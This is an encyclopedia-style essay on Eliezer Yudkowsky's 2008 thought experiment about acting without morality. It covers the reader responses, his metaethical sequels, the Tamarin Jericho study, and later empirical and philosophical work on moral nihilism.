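# Yudkowsky's "What Would You Do Without Morality?" thought experiment

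## What does the thought experiment ask, and what did readers answer?

In the short blog post *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, asks readers how they would act if somebody proved to them that nothing is right or wrong. He posted it on 29 June 2008 as part of a series on metaethics he wrote that summer. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he and the economist Robin Hanson mainly wrote at the time. The post and its comments are now on LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009.

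Metaethics is the study of what it means for something to be right or wrong and what, if anything, makes it so. People who disagree about whether one ought to tip a cab driver are having a moral dispute. A metaethicist would ask whether any answer could be true, and what would make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the field as a step back from particular moral disputes to the assumptions that all the parties share. According to the same entry, some metaethicists hold that their work has no practical implications. The entry treats this as doubtful, and warns that if the assumptions behind morality turn out to be suspect, our sense that morality is important may disappear too. Yudkowsky's question bears on this disagreement because he supposes one particular result in metaethics and asks what people would do next.

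Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. According to *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay defending realism, you are a realist if you think torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Some are nihilists, who hold that there are no moral facts, so nothing is right or wrong. Others are non-cognitivists, who hold that calling theft wrong expresses an attitude rather than a belief, so "theft is wrong" is neither true nor false. Many of the people who answered Yudkowsky were already anti-realists of some kind, which makes their answers harder to interpret than they look.

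### The text of the post

The post is about three hundred words long. Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that he has refuted whatever they consider the basis of morality and shown that nothing could replace it, so everything is permissible. He then adds a different kind of supposition: "Suppose I proved that all utilities equaled zero."

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If every outcome gets the same number, whether zero or any other, the agent has no preferences. The added sentence therefore applies to food, sleep, and everything else a person might care about, as well as morality, and it caused much of the later confusion.

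Yudkowsky expects resistance, so he grants, with some irony, that the reader's moral philosophy is as certain as 2 + 2 = 4. He asks readers to make an honest attempt at answering even if the supposition seems painful or seems to allow no good reply. He starts with questions about ordinary morality, asking whether readers would still tip cab drivers, whether they would cheat on their partners, and whether they would still drag an unconscious child off the train tracks.

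He then asks about food, which few people count as a moral matter. Would you eat only the cheapest food, since there is no reason to have fun, or very expensive food, since there is no reason to save money for tomorrow? One might expect a nihilist to wear black, write gloomy poetry and denounce altruists as fools, but he says there is no reason to do that either. He calls it a "cached thought", meaning an idea that people recall without having worked it out. Staying in bed is no solution, because you eventually get hungry and then have to decide what to do after eating. He also asks whether you would still try to be rational and, if not, what you would think instead.

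Most of these examples raise the same difficulty. If it were proven that there is no reason to do anything, there would be no reason to change one's life and no reason to carry on with it. Yudkowsky does not say what follows from that, or whether the child stays on the tracks. The post has no thesis or argument. He ends it by telling readers to close their eyes and take as long as they need, then repeating the question. He gave his own conclusion in later posts.

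Yudkowsky posted the sequel, *The Moral Void*, on the blog the next day, according to the archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a collection of his posts, includes the question but does not follow it with the sequel. In the web edition on Read the Sequences, the chapter after *What Would You Do Without Morality?* is *Changing Your Metaethics*, which he originally posted four weeks after the question.

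### Three suppositions in one question

Readers took the post to mean at least three things: that there are no moral facts, that nothing has any value, or that one no longer wants anything. The example of the child on the tracks shows how much these readings differ.

If the only difference is that there are no moral facts, then it is not true that you ought to save the child, and it would not be wrong to walk on. But you have lost only a belief. You still have your sympathies and reflexes, and very likely you still want the child to live. One commenter, who does believe in right and wrong, understood the question this way and expected to save the child regardless of what Yudkowsky had proved, largely out of instinct and habit.

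If nothing has any value, the child's survival is no better than its death. Eating is also no better than going hungry, since prudence and pleasure have no more value than duty. You may still feel an urge to save the child from the tracks, but you can find no reason to act on it. The child's life then depends on whether you act on impulses you cannot endorse.

If you no longer want anything, you see the child and do not move, because you have no preference between one action and another, not because you have decided against a rescue.

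The top comment distinguishes three cases. Without moral rightness, the commenter would do less for abstract goods but would still respond to desires and immediate circumstances. The commenter suspected that if they were persuaded that nothing has value, "my desires would slowly convince me that things had value again." If the persuasion extended to their basic desires, they would take no deliberate action.

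Yudkowsky's wording gives some support to each version. "Nothing is right" concerns moral facts, while "There's no reason you should have fun" concerns value in general. Read strictly, the sentence about utilities rules out preferences. But the person in the kitchen is hungry and eats, so some desires must remain. One commenter found this confusing because, to a hungry person, eating is better than not eating, which already looks like a difference in utility.

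Some commenters disagreed about whether utilities have anything to do with morality. One argued that your morals are your preferences, so a utility function can represent them as long as they are consistent. Another replied that a person can believe they ought not to eat a chocolate and still prefer to eat it. If morals and preferences can differ in this way, someone given a proof that nothing is right would still want the chocolate, and it would take a separate proof to show that every utility is zero.

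Pablo Stafforini challenged the commenters who had given up on morality but still spoke confidently of pursuing their own interests. He argued that nearly every reason for doubting morality is also a reason for doubting practical rationality, the idea that there is anything a person has reason to do. Someone who asks "why should I care about others?" will soon have to ask "why should I care about myself?" This is a good argument against an egoist who thinks that self-interest is rational and morality is not. It has less force against the commenter who compared a dislike of murder to a dislike of country music and saw no need to justify either, because that person claims to have only wants, not reasons.

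### The answers

The thread has 186 comments, some written years after the post. They show the range of responses thoughtful people give to the thought experiment, but they are not a survey. The commenters were readers of a rationality blog who chose to reply, and they were often answering different questions.

Most commenters, as one of them observed partway through, said it would make no difference, and the same observer suspected that this was mainly because they already thought moral claims meaningless or false. "I'd do everything that I do now," wrote one, and declared moral realism demolished. Another said that they acted on the consequences they liked, not on what was right in the abstract, and that only more courage would change their behaviour. (A commenter called Dynamically Linked doubted that such answers were honest.)

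The best argument for this answer came from a commenter who described their morality as an urge to care about other people and a system for helping them effectively. Someone could refute the system, for example by showing that charity makes the poor more dependent and leaves them worse off, and the commenter would then help in some other way. But an urge is neither true nor false, so it can't be disproved. This seems right if the urge remains, but the sentence about utilities, taken literally, rules that out.

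Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, was less sure. He said he would carry on as before at first, but he didn't know what he would do over time. He explained that some things he learns change his view of the world first, then how he relates to things, and finally what he does. He later guessed that if he knew all actions were worthless, he might eventually stop doing anything.

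Other readers expected to keep their daily habits but drop their larger commitments. The most detailed answer came from a vegan who gave a good deal of money to effective altruism projects, part of a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. This person would stop being vegan, donating, caring about Fairtrade and feeling guilty. They would also exploit overly friendly people, and might insult or punch strangers for fun if they were fairly sure of never meeting them again. Another reader would never have taken a degree, because their reasons for taking it were almost entirely altruistic.

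People do not always give up a practice when they stop accepting the moral argument that led them to it. At least one commenter had become a vegetarian fifteen years earlier because they believed that causing unnecessary suffering was wrong, and was still a vegetarian after they stopped believing that anything was wrong in the ordinary sense.

Other readers said they would do nothing or act at random. Ian C. reasoned that without a logical basis for any action he would have to sit still, which would kill him within days, though he added that he would never really do it. Someone replied that in that case he was not answering the question. Tiiba, taking the utilities literally, would pick actions at random. James Andrix objected to both that inaction and random action are also choices and need a reason as much as any other. Another commenter argued from physiology that without a motive there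 is no action, so they would lie as if in a coma until they died of thirst.

A later exchange between two readers shows what these answers assume. The first said they would eat when hunger became strong enough to override deliberation and would otherwise just sit there, as the "default state". When the second asked about boredom, company and better-tasting food, the first replied that those impulses were too weak to act on without a reason. The second reasonably questioned why sitting still should be the default, since humans do a lot more than that even when they are not thinking about morality. They came to suspect that they meant different things by "morality".

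A few said they would kill themselves. One hoped to have the courage to act on their convictions, since Yudkowsky would have destroyed their world, and another saw no remaining reason to care about anything, including themselves. The same answer appeared when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] What Would You Do Without Morality?* presented the post to LessWrong readers again. Lukas Gloor wrote there that he would keep his ethics as long as there was any chance that the proof was wrong. If there were no such chance, he would take the path of least resistance, which he described as some short-term pleasures and then a fairly painless suicide, because his aversion to suffering would still move him even though he could no longer justify it. In the same discussion, mwengler thought it slightly dishonest to say that one would still tip cab drivers, because people who tip because they want to find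 more utility in tipping than in not tipping, and so have not done what the thought experiment requires.

Fewer readers said they would act immorally. One commenter, who insisted they were not joking, wrote that without morality they would commit rape as often as they could get away with it, restrained only by fear of punishment. Another said they would do nothing if they lost all their goals, but if they lost only their moral goals, they would pursue the rest by means they had previously thought immoral. They added that this had happened to them several times. Two readers said they would try to keep the proof secret, one because they thought it would devastate people, and the other because they wanted everyone else to keep believing in morality and so keep behaving altruistically towards them.

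Some commenters answered from experience. One, who had their first existential crisis at fifteen, went through Yudkowsky's list item by item. They had worn black and written poetry, seen that there was no reason for those either, tried staying in bed, and stared at the wall after eating. In the end they did whatever felt best. Another had tried living without meaning for a week and found that not much changed. A third had come to anti-realism through the work of Joshua Greene and Richard Joyce, needed about a year to get over it, and became a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes. A fourth said, without elaborating, that they would be depressed and do nothing, "as empirically verified". These accounts differ from one another, and they describe losing a belief rather than losing every preference, but they are still better evidence than guesses.

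The remaining group rejected the question. The commenter mtraven called it "spectacularly ill-posed" because it blurs morality with values in general. mtraven argued that a person stripped of all values would be clinically depressed, while a person stripped only of morality would be a psychopath, who functions quite well. Joseph Knecht agreed that the post confused morality with motivation, as if morality were what gets people out of bed. But he denied that people without morality are psychopaths, saying that he and many others in the thread did not believe in morality and behaved normally. He thought "there is no morality" was obviously false if it meant that nothing in the human brain corresponds to morality, but obviously true if it meant that no objective morality exists apart from thinking beings.

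Others objected that the thought experiment gave too little detail to reason from. Woozle argued in *What Would You Do Without Morality*, a page on LessWrong's old wiki, that the answer depends on exactly how morality was refuted, because those details would change one's picture of reality. A commenter made a similar point about creationism. If creationism were true, the world would differ from ours in many ways besides containing a proof of it. The same may hold for a world in which every moral belief is false, if such a world is even coherent.

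Michael Vassar tried to repair the question. He imagined building a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early term for a powerful AI built to do what is right or good for people, and having it act on his extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer. The machine runs, displays a pretty light show and does nothing else. Experts check the code and find no fault. He tries again with completely different code, perhaps millions of times, and gets the light show every time. This version at least gives a way for a person to learn that nothing was worth doing, and it starts from that person's own values. Vassar was disappointed that hardly anyone engaged with it. The one substantial reply began with the suggestion to look at the code and figure out what had happened.

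In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky wrote that there had been numerous objections to the question, "as well there should have been", but that more than one kind of person could still benefit from being asked it.

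## What is the question for in Yudkowsky's account of morality?

Yudkowsky thought the question could help somebody who says that a dilemma has no right answer. His example in *The Moral Void* is a young man in Vichy France who must either care for his mother or fight for the Resistance. Even if both choices are wrong and he will deserve blame for either, he still has to pick one, so it makes sense to ask which he will pick.

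The question also separates what people care about from what their theories tell them to care about. Yudkowsky noticed that nobody in the thread had proposed to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives). Some people believe, mistakenly in his view, that morality must come down to this because evolution gave us our moral feelings. But once they suppose that morality is gone, the project has no appeal, since it would help nobody and donating eggs and sperm wouldn't be much fun. He says the same of anyone who thinks that the meaning of life is to play non-zero-sum games (in which everybody can gain at once) because the universe trends towards them.

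You would probably still want to save the child on the train tracks after giving up your theory of morality. By contrast, people who pursue genetic fitness as a duty do so only because their theory implies that it is moral, so without the theory they would have no motive to pursue it.

This is a good argument against people who think they care about children for the sake of their genes, but it works less well as a general test of what someone values. The vegan in the original thread expected to give up veganism and charity along with morality, which would put those commitments in the same class as the egg donations. But perhaps the vegan cares about doing what is right, and relies on that when sympathy is weak. Many people would call that conscientious. The contrast shows that some of our values don't depend on a moral theory, but not that the ones that do are mistakes.

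### The Tamarin study

Yudkowsky also worries that a theory can suppress sympathies people already have. His evidence is a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, who gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story of Joshua at Jericho, where the Israelites kill everyone in the city. Tamarin asked the children whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Another 168 children read a similar story about a General Lin in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago. Yudkowsky concludes that religious teaching gives children an off-switch for their morality that anyone can flip by saying "God".

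*A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015), an article that draws on Tamarin's 1973 book and was published on the advocacy site Mondoweiss, mostly supports these figures. It gives the same numbers for General Lin but somewhat different ones for Joshua.

| Story and source | Total approval | Partial approval or disapproval | Total disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua, in *The Moral Void* | 66% | 8% | 26% |
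| Joshua, in Mondoweiss | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| General Lin, in both | 7% | 18% | 75% |

*How Joshua claimed a 20th-century victim* (Vallely, 1997) also reports that 60 percent of the children approved of Joshua. In both sets of figures, the children judged the two massacres very differently.

Yudkowsky's explanation has a problem, because both commanders have a god's orders. In the Lin story, as Vallely prints it, the Chinese war-god appears to the general in a dream, promises him victory and orders him to kill everyone in the cities because they belong to other religions. The difference is that Joshua's god and people are the children's own. Tamarin concluded that chauvinism influences moral judgement and that uncritical teaching of the Bible forms prejudices.

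He also asked the children whether it would be good for the Israeli army to treat a conquered Arab village as Joshua had treated Jericho. Nearly half of those who fully approved of Joshua also fully approved of the army doing so, although the question mentions no divine command, according to an account quoted in *Joshua vs General Lin* (Orthoprax, 2006). But some children did cite God's promise or order when they defended Joshua, usually along with a fear that the Israelites would mix with other peoples.

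The comparison has another weakness, because the children who judged General Lin all came from one school in Tel Aviv, and approval of Joshua varied a lot between schools. In two groups from left-wing kibbutzim, about a third of the children fully approved of him, compared with 95 percent of the boys at one religious school. But a third is still far more than the 7 percent who approved of Lin, so the choice of school probably can't explain the whole gap.

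Later experiments by the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues are more directly relevant to the claim about God. The Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions Killing, the People Listen* reports that they studied students at Brigham Young University, where nearly everyone believes in God and the Bible, and at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where about half believe in God. The results suggest that scriptural violence sanctioned by God can increase aggression, especially in believers, though aggression isn't the same as a moral judgement.

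One commenter on *The Moral Void* defended the children who accepted God's word about Jericho, arguing that they were following the same policy as a child who looks both ways before crossing the street because a parent says so, without understanding why. The policy is usually good for children, although it gives a terrible result here. On this view, the children haven't switched off their morality, because deferring to authority is part of it.

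The study also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky, who needs at least the judgement about the child on the tracks to stay fixed whatever else a person believes. If a story about one's own people can reverse a judgement about a massacre, then moral judgements can change with a person's other beliefs.

### The stone tablet

Yudkowsky suggests that for some adults the off-switch is "morality" itself. He once proposed a horrible interview question for applicants to work on Friendly AI, which was whether they would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do. Those who answered yes would have to say how right it would need to be, and for how many babies.

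The stone tablet is a version of the same problem. In it, morality is written into the structure of the universe, and the inscription turns out to be "Pain Is Good". Yudkowsky asks what you would have wished to read, not whether you would obey. Would the best news be that people should die of old age, or that they should live as long as they want? He suggests acting on your answer ("Maybe you should just do that?"). If you can answer, you were already judging the tablet by some standard of your own.

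One commenter, replying as a realist, said that if the tablet called pain good, they would reject their intuition that pain is bad rather than rebel, as people have had to reject many other intuitions, because that is what "morality" means. The commenter also ruled out writing a tablet to suit their own intuitions, because "so could a psychopath". Another commenter argued more formally that if there is an objective morality and it requires killing babies, then "why should you listen?" means "if you should kill babies, why should you do it?" On this view, refusing would be like learning that 2 and 2 make 5 and declining to admit it.

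I agree with the realist that someone who grants that the tablet settles what is right can't also ask whether it is right to follow it. But Yudkowsky can fairly ask why an inscription should settle anything. Another reader couldn't imagine what could prove a tablet authentic, and thought that truly believing in it would already mean giving in to it.

The tablet seems strange largely because it gives no reasons. A later commenter compared it to a mathematical tablet that lists surprising theorems without proofs. We would hesitate to believe those theorems too, until somebody took us through the proofs. If moral truths came with similar arguments, a realist could revise an intuition for a reason instead of simply deferring to the tablet. Yudkowsky's example therefore counts against a realism in which morality consists of unexplained commands, but not against other kinds of realism.

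Another commenter called the argument ethical egoism, the view that one ought to do whatever serves oneself, because it seems to assume that whatever you want is right. One could equally ask why you should listen to an objective morality that tells you to save lives. Yudkowsky had no full answer to either objection until a month later, when he explained what he thought "right" means.

### A line of retreat

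He prepared for that explanation in *Changing Your Metaethics*, posted on 27 July 2008. He writes that people agree that killing is wrong far more easily than they agree on why, yet they often insist that all morality collapses if their own metaethics is false. He imagines a panel that includes a theist, a follower of Ayn Rand and a Platonist. They all condemn killing but disagree about what makes it wrong, and each maintains that only their own theory prevents murder. Most of them must be mistaken about the theory, but they still condemn killing.

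People who believe morality comes from a source such as God can't examine their theory calmly, because they think they would lose too much if it failed. So Yudkowsky offers them a line of retreat, his term for working out in advance how one would cope if a cherished belief proved false. You can tell a theist that obeying God was always their own decision, and that they could be good without orders. The same reply works for other supposed sources of morality. If your theory no longer requires you to save lives, you can still drag a child off the train tracks. He adds that perhaps whatever you would do without morality is your morality.

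Yudkowsky wants readers to keep hold of what matters to them while they change their minds about what morality is. He says he isn't trying to show that there is no morality.

Taken literally, the remark about "your morality" covers too much, because a hungry person would go on eating without morality, and eating isn't a moral principle. The commenter behemoth raised a different problem, which is that an adult may drop a religious theory of morality and keep the morals, but a society that does so can't assume its children will have the same morals, since nobody has given them the old reason to listen. This limits what a whole society could conclude from the line of retreat, but doesn't refute it, since the line of retreat concerns one person who already has values and is afraid of losing them.

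### The missing tag

Two days later Yudkowsky gave his own theory in *The Meaning of Right*. To explain where the feeling of rightness comes from, he describes a simple planning machine that saves children, for example from an oncoming train. The machine searches forward from its possible actions and labels every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations where the child lives and labels everything that leads to them. If flipping a switch stops the train, and pulling a string flips the switch, the backward search labels both. When the two sets of labels meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out.

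Yudkowsky thinks "should" is how a much more complicated process of this kind feels to the person running it. Physics doesn't tag events as right, though rightness seems to belong to the event, like an XML tag (a label that programmers attach to a piece of data). A nihilist may conclude that everything is worth nothing, but Yudkowsky replies that a missing tag is different from a tag that reads zero. An item in a shop with no price label isn't free. Even a value of zero wouldn't oblige anybody to act like the gloomy nihilist of the original post.

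This is his answer to the puzzling sentence in the original post about all utilities equalling zero. Suppose you rank outcomes by your own utility function u, and each outcome also has a value t that comes from the universe. If t is zero everywhere, u + t equals u, and you still prefer the child alive. Your preferences disappear only if you replace u with t, and t being zero gives you no reason to do that.

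The reply works against someone who infers "I have no reason to want it" from "the universe assigns no value to this". It doesn't explain what a person would do if u itself were zero everywhere, which is the case the original sentence describes. Yudkowsky has in effect rejected that supposition.

### The rightness function and the murder pill

Yudkowsky says that "right" refers to an enormous computation, called the rightness function here, rather than to a tag. The function evaluates a situation by whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there was justice, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them. Nobody can write the function down, because it is too large and its users don't know what is in it.

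A property can be real without being a tag attached to an object. For example, if you divide seventeen objects into groups of five, the remainder is 2. The 2 isn't attached to any of the objects, but anyone who says the remainder is 3 is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks moral judgements can be true or false in the same way, as long as the function being applied is fixed.

Yudkowsky's account depends on rightness being a fixed function. He defines it as Right(situation), with the values already built in, rather than as Right(person, situation), which first looks up what the person values and then applies those values. Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Under Right(person, situation), killing becomes right for you once the pill takes effect, but under Yudkowsky's definition it stays wrong, because the pill doesn't change the answer to "Did anyone get killed?" You might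 well kill someone, but something other than morality would be controlling you.

This is his answer to the charge of egoism, since wanting something, or even thinking it right, doesn't make it right. *Changing Your Metaethics* makes the same distinction with a calculator. "What is 2 + 3?" is a different question from "What do I output when someone presses 2, + and 3?", although the calculator computes both answers internally.

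Yudkowsky also says there is no general rule to obey intuitions. A person can examine an intuition, weigh it against everything else they care about, and reject it. His example is a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky offers him an ordinary argument, that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent, and doesn't claim that the argument must win because Yudkowsky's own intuition supports it.

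This leads to what he calls moral normality, in which you keep "the same morals as before" and go on having the same arguments about them. People who thought a theory required them to reject love or kindness can accept them again. But he concedes that some hopes are lost, because there is no source of morality outside humanity, no procedure that always gives a trustworthy answer, and no argument that would persuade every possible mind. A realist who cared about those things would be unlikely to call the result normal.

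### Is the argument circular, or relativist?

Yudkowsky's rightness function is easy to accuse of circularity. If asked why happiness is good, he replaces "good" with what it stands for, so the question becomes why happiness matches a list that includes happiness. He compares this to asking why 4 = 4. The British philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that, for any natural property, one can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation, and that the question only seems open because nobody can write the computation out. He admits that he is judging human values by human values, but says this is unavoidable because a person who set their values aside would have nothing to examine them with.

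In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) criticized a later essay, "By Which It May Be Judged", in which Yudkowsky argues that morality is "logic all the way down". Pigliucci agreed that if three people find a pie together, a fair division gives each of them a third. But he thought Yudkowsky had "sneaked in the assumption" that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, which neither logic nor physics can justify. Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci takes those for morality from biology, in particular from the needs of conscious social animals.

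Ian, a commenter on Pigliucci's blog, suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed. He suggested that biology could explain why humans care about this function and not one that counts paperclips, while logic determines what the function implies about a case. Pigliucci answered that this wouldn't be logic all the way down, which seems a fair criticism of the slogan. But the murder pill is a problem for his own view. If human nature supplies the axioms, a change in human nature ought to change what is right, and Yudkowsky's fixed function avoids that. Neither of them can offer an argument that would give a paperclip maximiser a reason to care about people, and Yudkowsky says outright that none exists.

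The charge of relativism is harder to answer. Several readers of *The Meaning of Right* pointed out that two people might have different functions. One imagined Bob, whose function amounts to satisfying preferences, and Sally, whose function amounts to following rules that every rational agent could will. Both know all the facts and reason perfectly, yet they still disagree. Each function is fixed, but that doesn't determine which one "right" refers to. The same reader asked what we could say about Nazis whose conduct did fit their own function. Another wrote that "Nothing has been solved" and that Yudkowsky had only restated an old choice between an idealised standard for everyone and a separate standard for each person.

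Yudkowsky replies that human minds are similar enough to give much hope of agreement. We can't tell how many of today's apparent clashes of values would survive if both sides knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Where a difference did survive, he wouldn't compromise. If one of the three people dividing the pie is a psychopath who demands all of it, the fair division is still a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. At least for those of us who aren't psychopaths, this also answers the worry that a psychopath could write his own tablet.

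Yudkowsky's account differs from the familiar relativism on which killing becomes right for whoever approves of it, as the pill example shows. But if Bob and Sally do have different functions, they mean different things by "right" and don't contradict each other when they argue, though most people think they do. Yudkowsky's defence therefore depends on how far human values would converge. He gives reasons to hope that they would but doesn't prove it.

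Some of the resistance may come from how Yudkowsky presented the theory. Robin Hanson asked for a summary, and asked whether the arguments built into the function are those that would move us to act or only those that would make us agree that an act is "moral". If they only make us agree, he wrote, we still don't know what we are agreeing to. Yudkowsky accepted that a summary was needed but preferred to write first and summarise afterwards. He added that there should be a separate word for the part of our values that concerns other people and that we expect others to share, since people call this part "morality" too. One reader said this short comment cleared up the last of their confusion, two years after they first read the series. In October 2013, LessWrong readers were still commenting on a post called "Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?"

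## Would losing morality really change so little?

Yudkowsky's line of retreat depends on the prediction that people would behave much the same if they stopped believing in right and wrong. If they became crueller or lazier instead, telling them that they would still pull the child off the tracks would be false comfort. In 2008 the evidence for this prediction was mostly what readers said about themselves, and some of those readers doubted that such reports were worth much.

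### Would people admit it?

Dynamically Linked, the commenter who distrusted the reassuring answers to *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, pointed out that most moral philosophies forbid cheating, stealing and murder. If everyone became convinced that these philosophies were baseless, there would probably be more of all three. But nobody wants to say in public that they would start doing these things. They may not want to believe it either, in which case their answers are sincere but wrong.

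One reader replied that this guess assumes people refrain from stealing because of a moral philosophy. If sympathy or habit restrains them, refuting the philosophy won't change their behavior. Michael Vassar said that his own moral philosophy had been his main reason for thinking he should steal and cheat. Another reader, posting under their real name, expected to do things they currently considered immoral and didn't regard this as a dark secret. Shame could explain many of the answers but not all of them, since others in the thread admitted to much worse.

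As a test, a commenter called Unknown asked whether the people who said that morality made no difference to them would behave differently if they had the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Several replied that of course they would, just as they would if they had a billion dollars. One would have bugged the Oval Office to expose the Bush administration. Another expected to do some perverted things at first and feel guilty about them. These answers suggest that fear of getting caught restrains people a good deal, but they don't show how much restraint moral belief adds beyond sympathy, because someone wearing the ring still has both.

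Even an honest answer may be a bad prediction of what someone would do. A later reader objected that the post uses intuition to settle a question of fact, and that the question is vague. It could be about someone with no moral beliefs, someone who believes nothing is right or wrong, or someone who has found out that their own moral beliefs are mistaken, and that someone could be you, a randomly chosen person, or a whole society. Someone replied that intuition can still offer useful hints about facts, and that nobody can decide what they *should* do without it. This is a fair defence of the exercise as a way to find out what you care about, but it doesn't make the answers good predictions.

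People who have changed their minds offer better evidence. In *On Being Okay with the Truth*, a LessWrong writer says he was miserable after losing his Christian faith in 2007, and then completely reversed his metaethical views twice. He never wanted to rape anyone, steal from the elderly, or stop caring about the poor. However, he always believed that people have reasons to praise some actions and condemn others, so he was never a nihilist. By contrast, a commenter in the original thread recalled convincing a Catholic boy in high school that nothing is right. The boy attempted suicide that day, although he later found a happy relationship.

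### An experiment on the street

Psychologists can measure what people do instead of asking them. In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) used priming, briefly exposing people to an idea to see whether it affects what they do next. A street canvasser was collecting for a charity that helps impoverished children. Some passersby first heard a question inviting them to agree that some things are simply right or wrong, wherever in the world you come from. Others heard one inviting them to agree that culture and upbringing shape our values, so no moral question has an absolutely right answer. A control group heard neither question, according to Boston College, where Young works.

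According to the abstract of *Moral realism as moral motivation*, the people who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either of the other groups. Young and Durwin repeated the comparison with online participants and concluded that priming a belief in moral realism increases charitable giving.

That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that doubt makes people less generous. The passersby who heard the anti-realist question seem to have donated about as often as those who heard no question. The realist question may have reminded people of morality just before the canvasser asked for money. Agreeing aloud that some things are wrong everywhere also makes it awkward to then refuse to help poor children, whatever you think about metaethics.

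Another problem, raised in *moral realism as moral motivation* (2015), a personal blog post that borrows the paper's title, is that one canvasser carried out the whole street experiment. A canvasser who believed in moral realism might have tried harder with people who had just heard the realist question. The blogger also doubts that the questions changed anybody's philosophical views, even briefly.

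Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a proof that nothing is right, while the passersby heard one leading question from a stranger. Even those who agreed with the anti-realist version had not agreed that nothing is right. Someone can think there are no absolute answers and still think helping poor children is right by the standards they grew up with. So the experiment is weak evidence of how people would act if they were fully convinced that nothing is right.

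### The next generation

The people who answered in 2008 were already adults. Their children may not learn the same habits, as behemoth warned about religious morality.

In the comments on *On Being Okay with the Truth*, one reader explained how this might happen. Adults have to teach children to behave well, but children can set up a hierarchy of bullies without being taught, as in *Lord of the Flies*. Almost everyone copies the morality around them, sometimes with parts missing, instead of inventing their own. A shared morality also helps people punish wrongdoers. If you stop a thief who has robbed somebody else, you risk getting hurt and gain nothing, so a society has to agree on what counts as harm and reward those who step in. Another commenter thought that people who fear nihilism are worried about losing control over other people's behaviour, not about their own.

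Someone replied that the core of morality is inherited: care for relatives, empathy, and willingness to cooperate with those who cooperate. The first reader agreed that these tendencies are natural but thought that bullying comes more easily. A third doubted that the choice is between morality and a pecking order, since even a group ruled by the strong probably has a rule against stealing from them. Shared rules can therefore exist without moral belief. They can also be cruel, and the third reader pointed out that peer pressure works perfectly well when a school class picks on its least popular members.

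The objection therefore works only if parents who believe nothing is right would stop teaching their children to be decent. Most would still love their children and want other people to like them, which is reason enough to teach them not to hit or steal. It is less of a reason to teach them to care about strangers abroad, who will never be in a position to like or dislike them.

Commenters in the original thread also disagreed about the effect on society. One predicted about a month of increased crime and demand for black nail polish, after which people would go on wincing at blood and feeling guilty. Another expected a lasting change in some people's behavior, and cited Voltaire's warning about servants stealing the silverware. Neither had any evidence, and testimony from individuals can't settle the matter, since most of them grew up among people who believed in right and wrong.

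### Is self-interest any safer?

Many readers who gave up morality said they would do what they wanted. Stafforini warned them that the same doubts apply to self-interest. The commenter who had become an anti-realist after reading Greene and Joyce accepted this, and wrote that arguments that one should be rational had no force either, because the only argument for rationality would be a moral one.

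In *If Nothing Matters*, the philosopher Guy Kahane explains why doubts about morality can spread to self-interest. He distinguishes moral nihilism from a more radical nihilism, on which nothing is good or bad in any way and there is no reason to do, want or feel anything. If only moral nihilism is true, you may still have reasons to look after yourself. But a common argument for moral nihilism is that no requirement could apply to us regardless of what we want, and many philosophers now think that prudence involves exactly this kind of requirement. If you ought to see a dentist to prevent a toothache next month, even though you don't care about that toothache at all, this requirement is as mysterious as a moral requirement to help a stranger.

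Some philosophers go further and argue that without objective reasons, we would have no reason even to take the means to our own ends, since we could just as well give up ends that are worthless. Kahane doesn't rely on this argument because he is concerned with how people would behave. He grants that they would probably keep pursuing whatever they still cared about, and do so intelligently.

A reader who claims to have only wants and says "I would just do what I want" is therefore predicting that those wants will still be there. Kahane thinks many of them would disappear.

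### Hare's student

Kahane begins with a story told by the British philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss student staying with Hare read Camus and concluded, in despair, that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that it expresses somebody's concern, and the student admitted that he was concerned about many things. Hare says this ended the crisis, which he thought came from a mistake about language.

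Derek Parfit, a moral realist, thought Hare had missed the obvious reply to the student, that some things, such as suffering, really do matter. On this view, the student understood the word "matters" but was wrong to think that nothing does. J. L. Mackie's view offers a third diagnosis. He held that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values, and that there aren't any. If Parfit is right about what "matters" means and Hare is right about what the world contains, the student made no mistake.

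Kahane thinks this last possibility is fairly likely. He agrees with Yudkowsky that it would give us no reason for gloom or for carrying on as before. But *believing* it could still have effects. Even Mackie, who saw no good reason to abandon our concerns, admitted that losing the belief in objective values can make those concerns decay, at least for a time.

Kahane observes that what we care about changes with what we think is valuable. If you used to think bird-watching was very valuable and now find it completely pointless, you will probably stop caring about it. Somebody who believes that nothing matters has concluded the same about everything, including friendship, justice, their career and their children's future. Kahane argues that if we came to believe this, many of our concerns would fade, unless our beliefs about value have no influence on what we care about.

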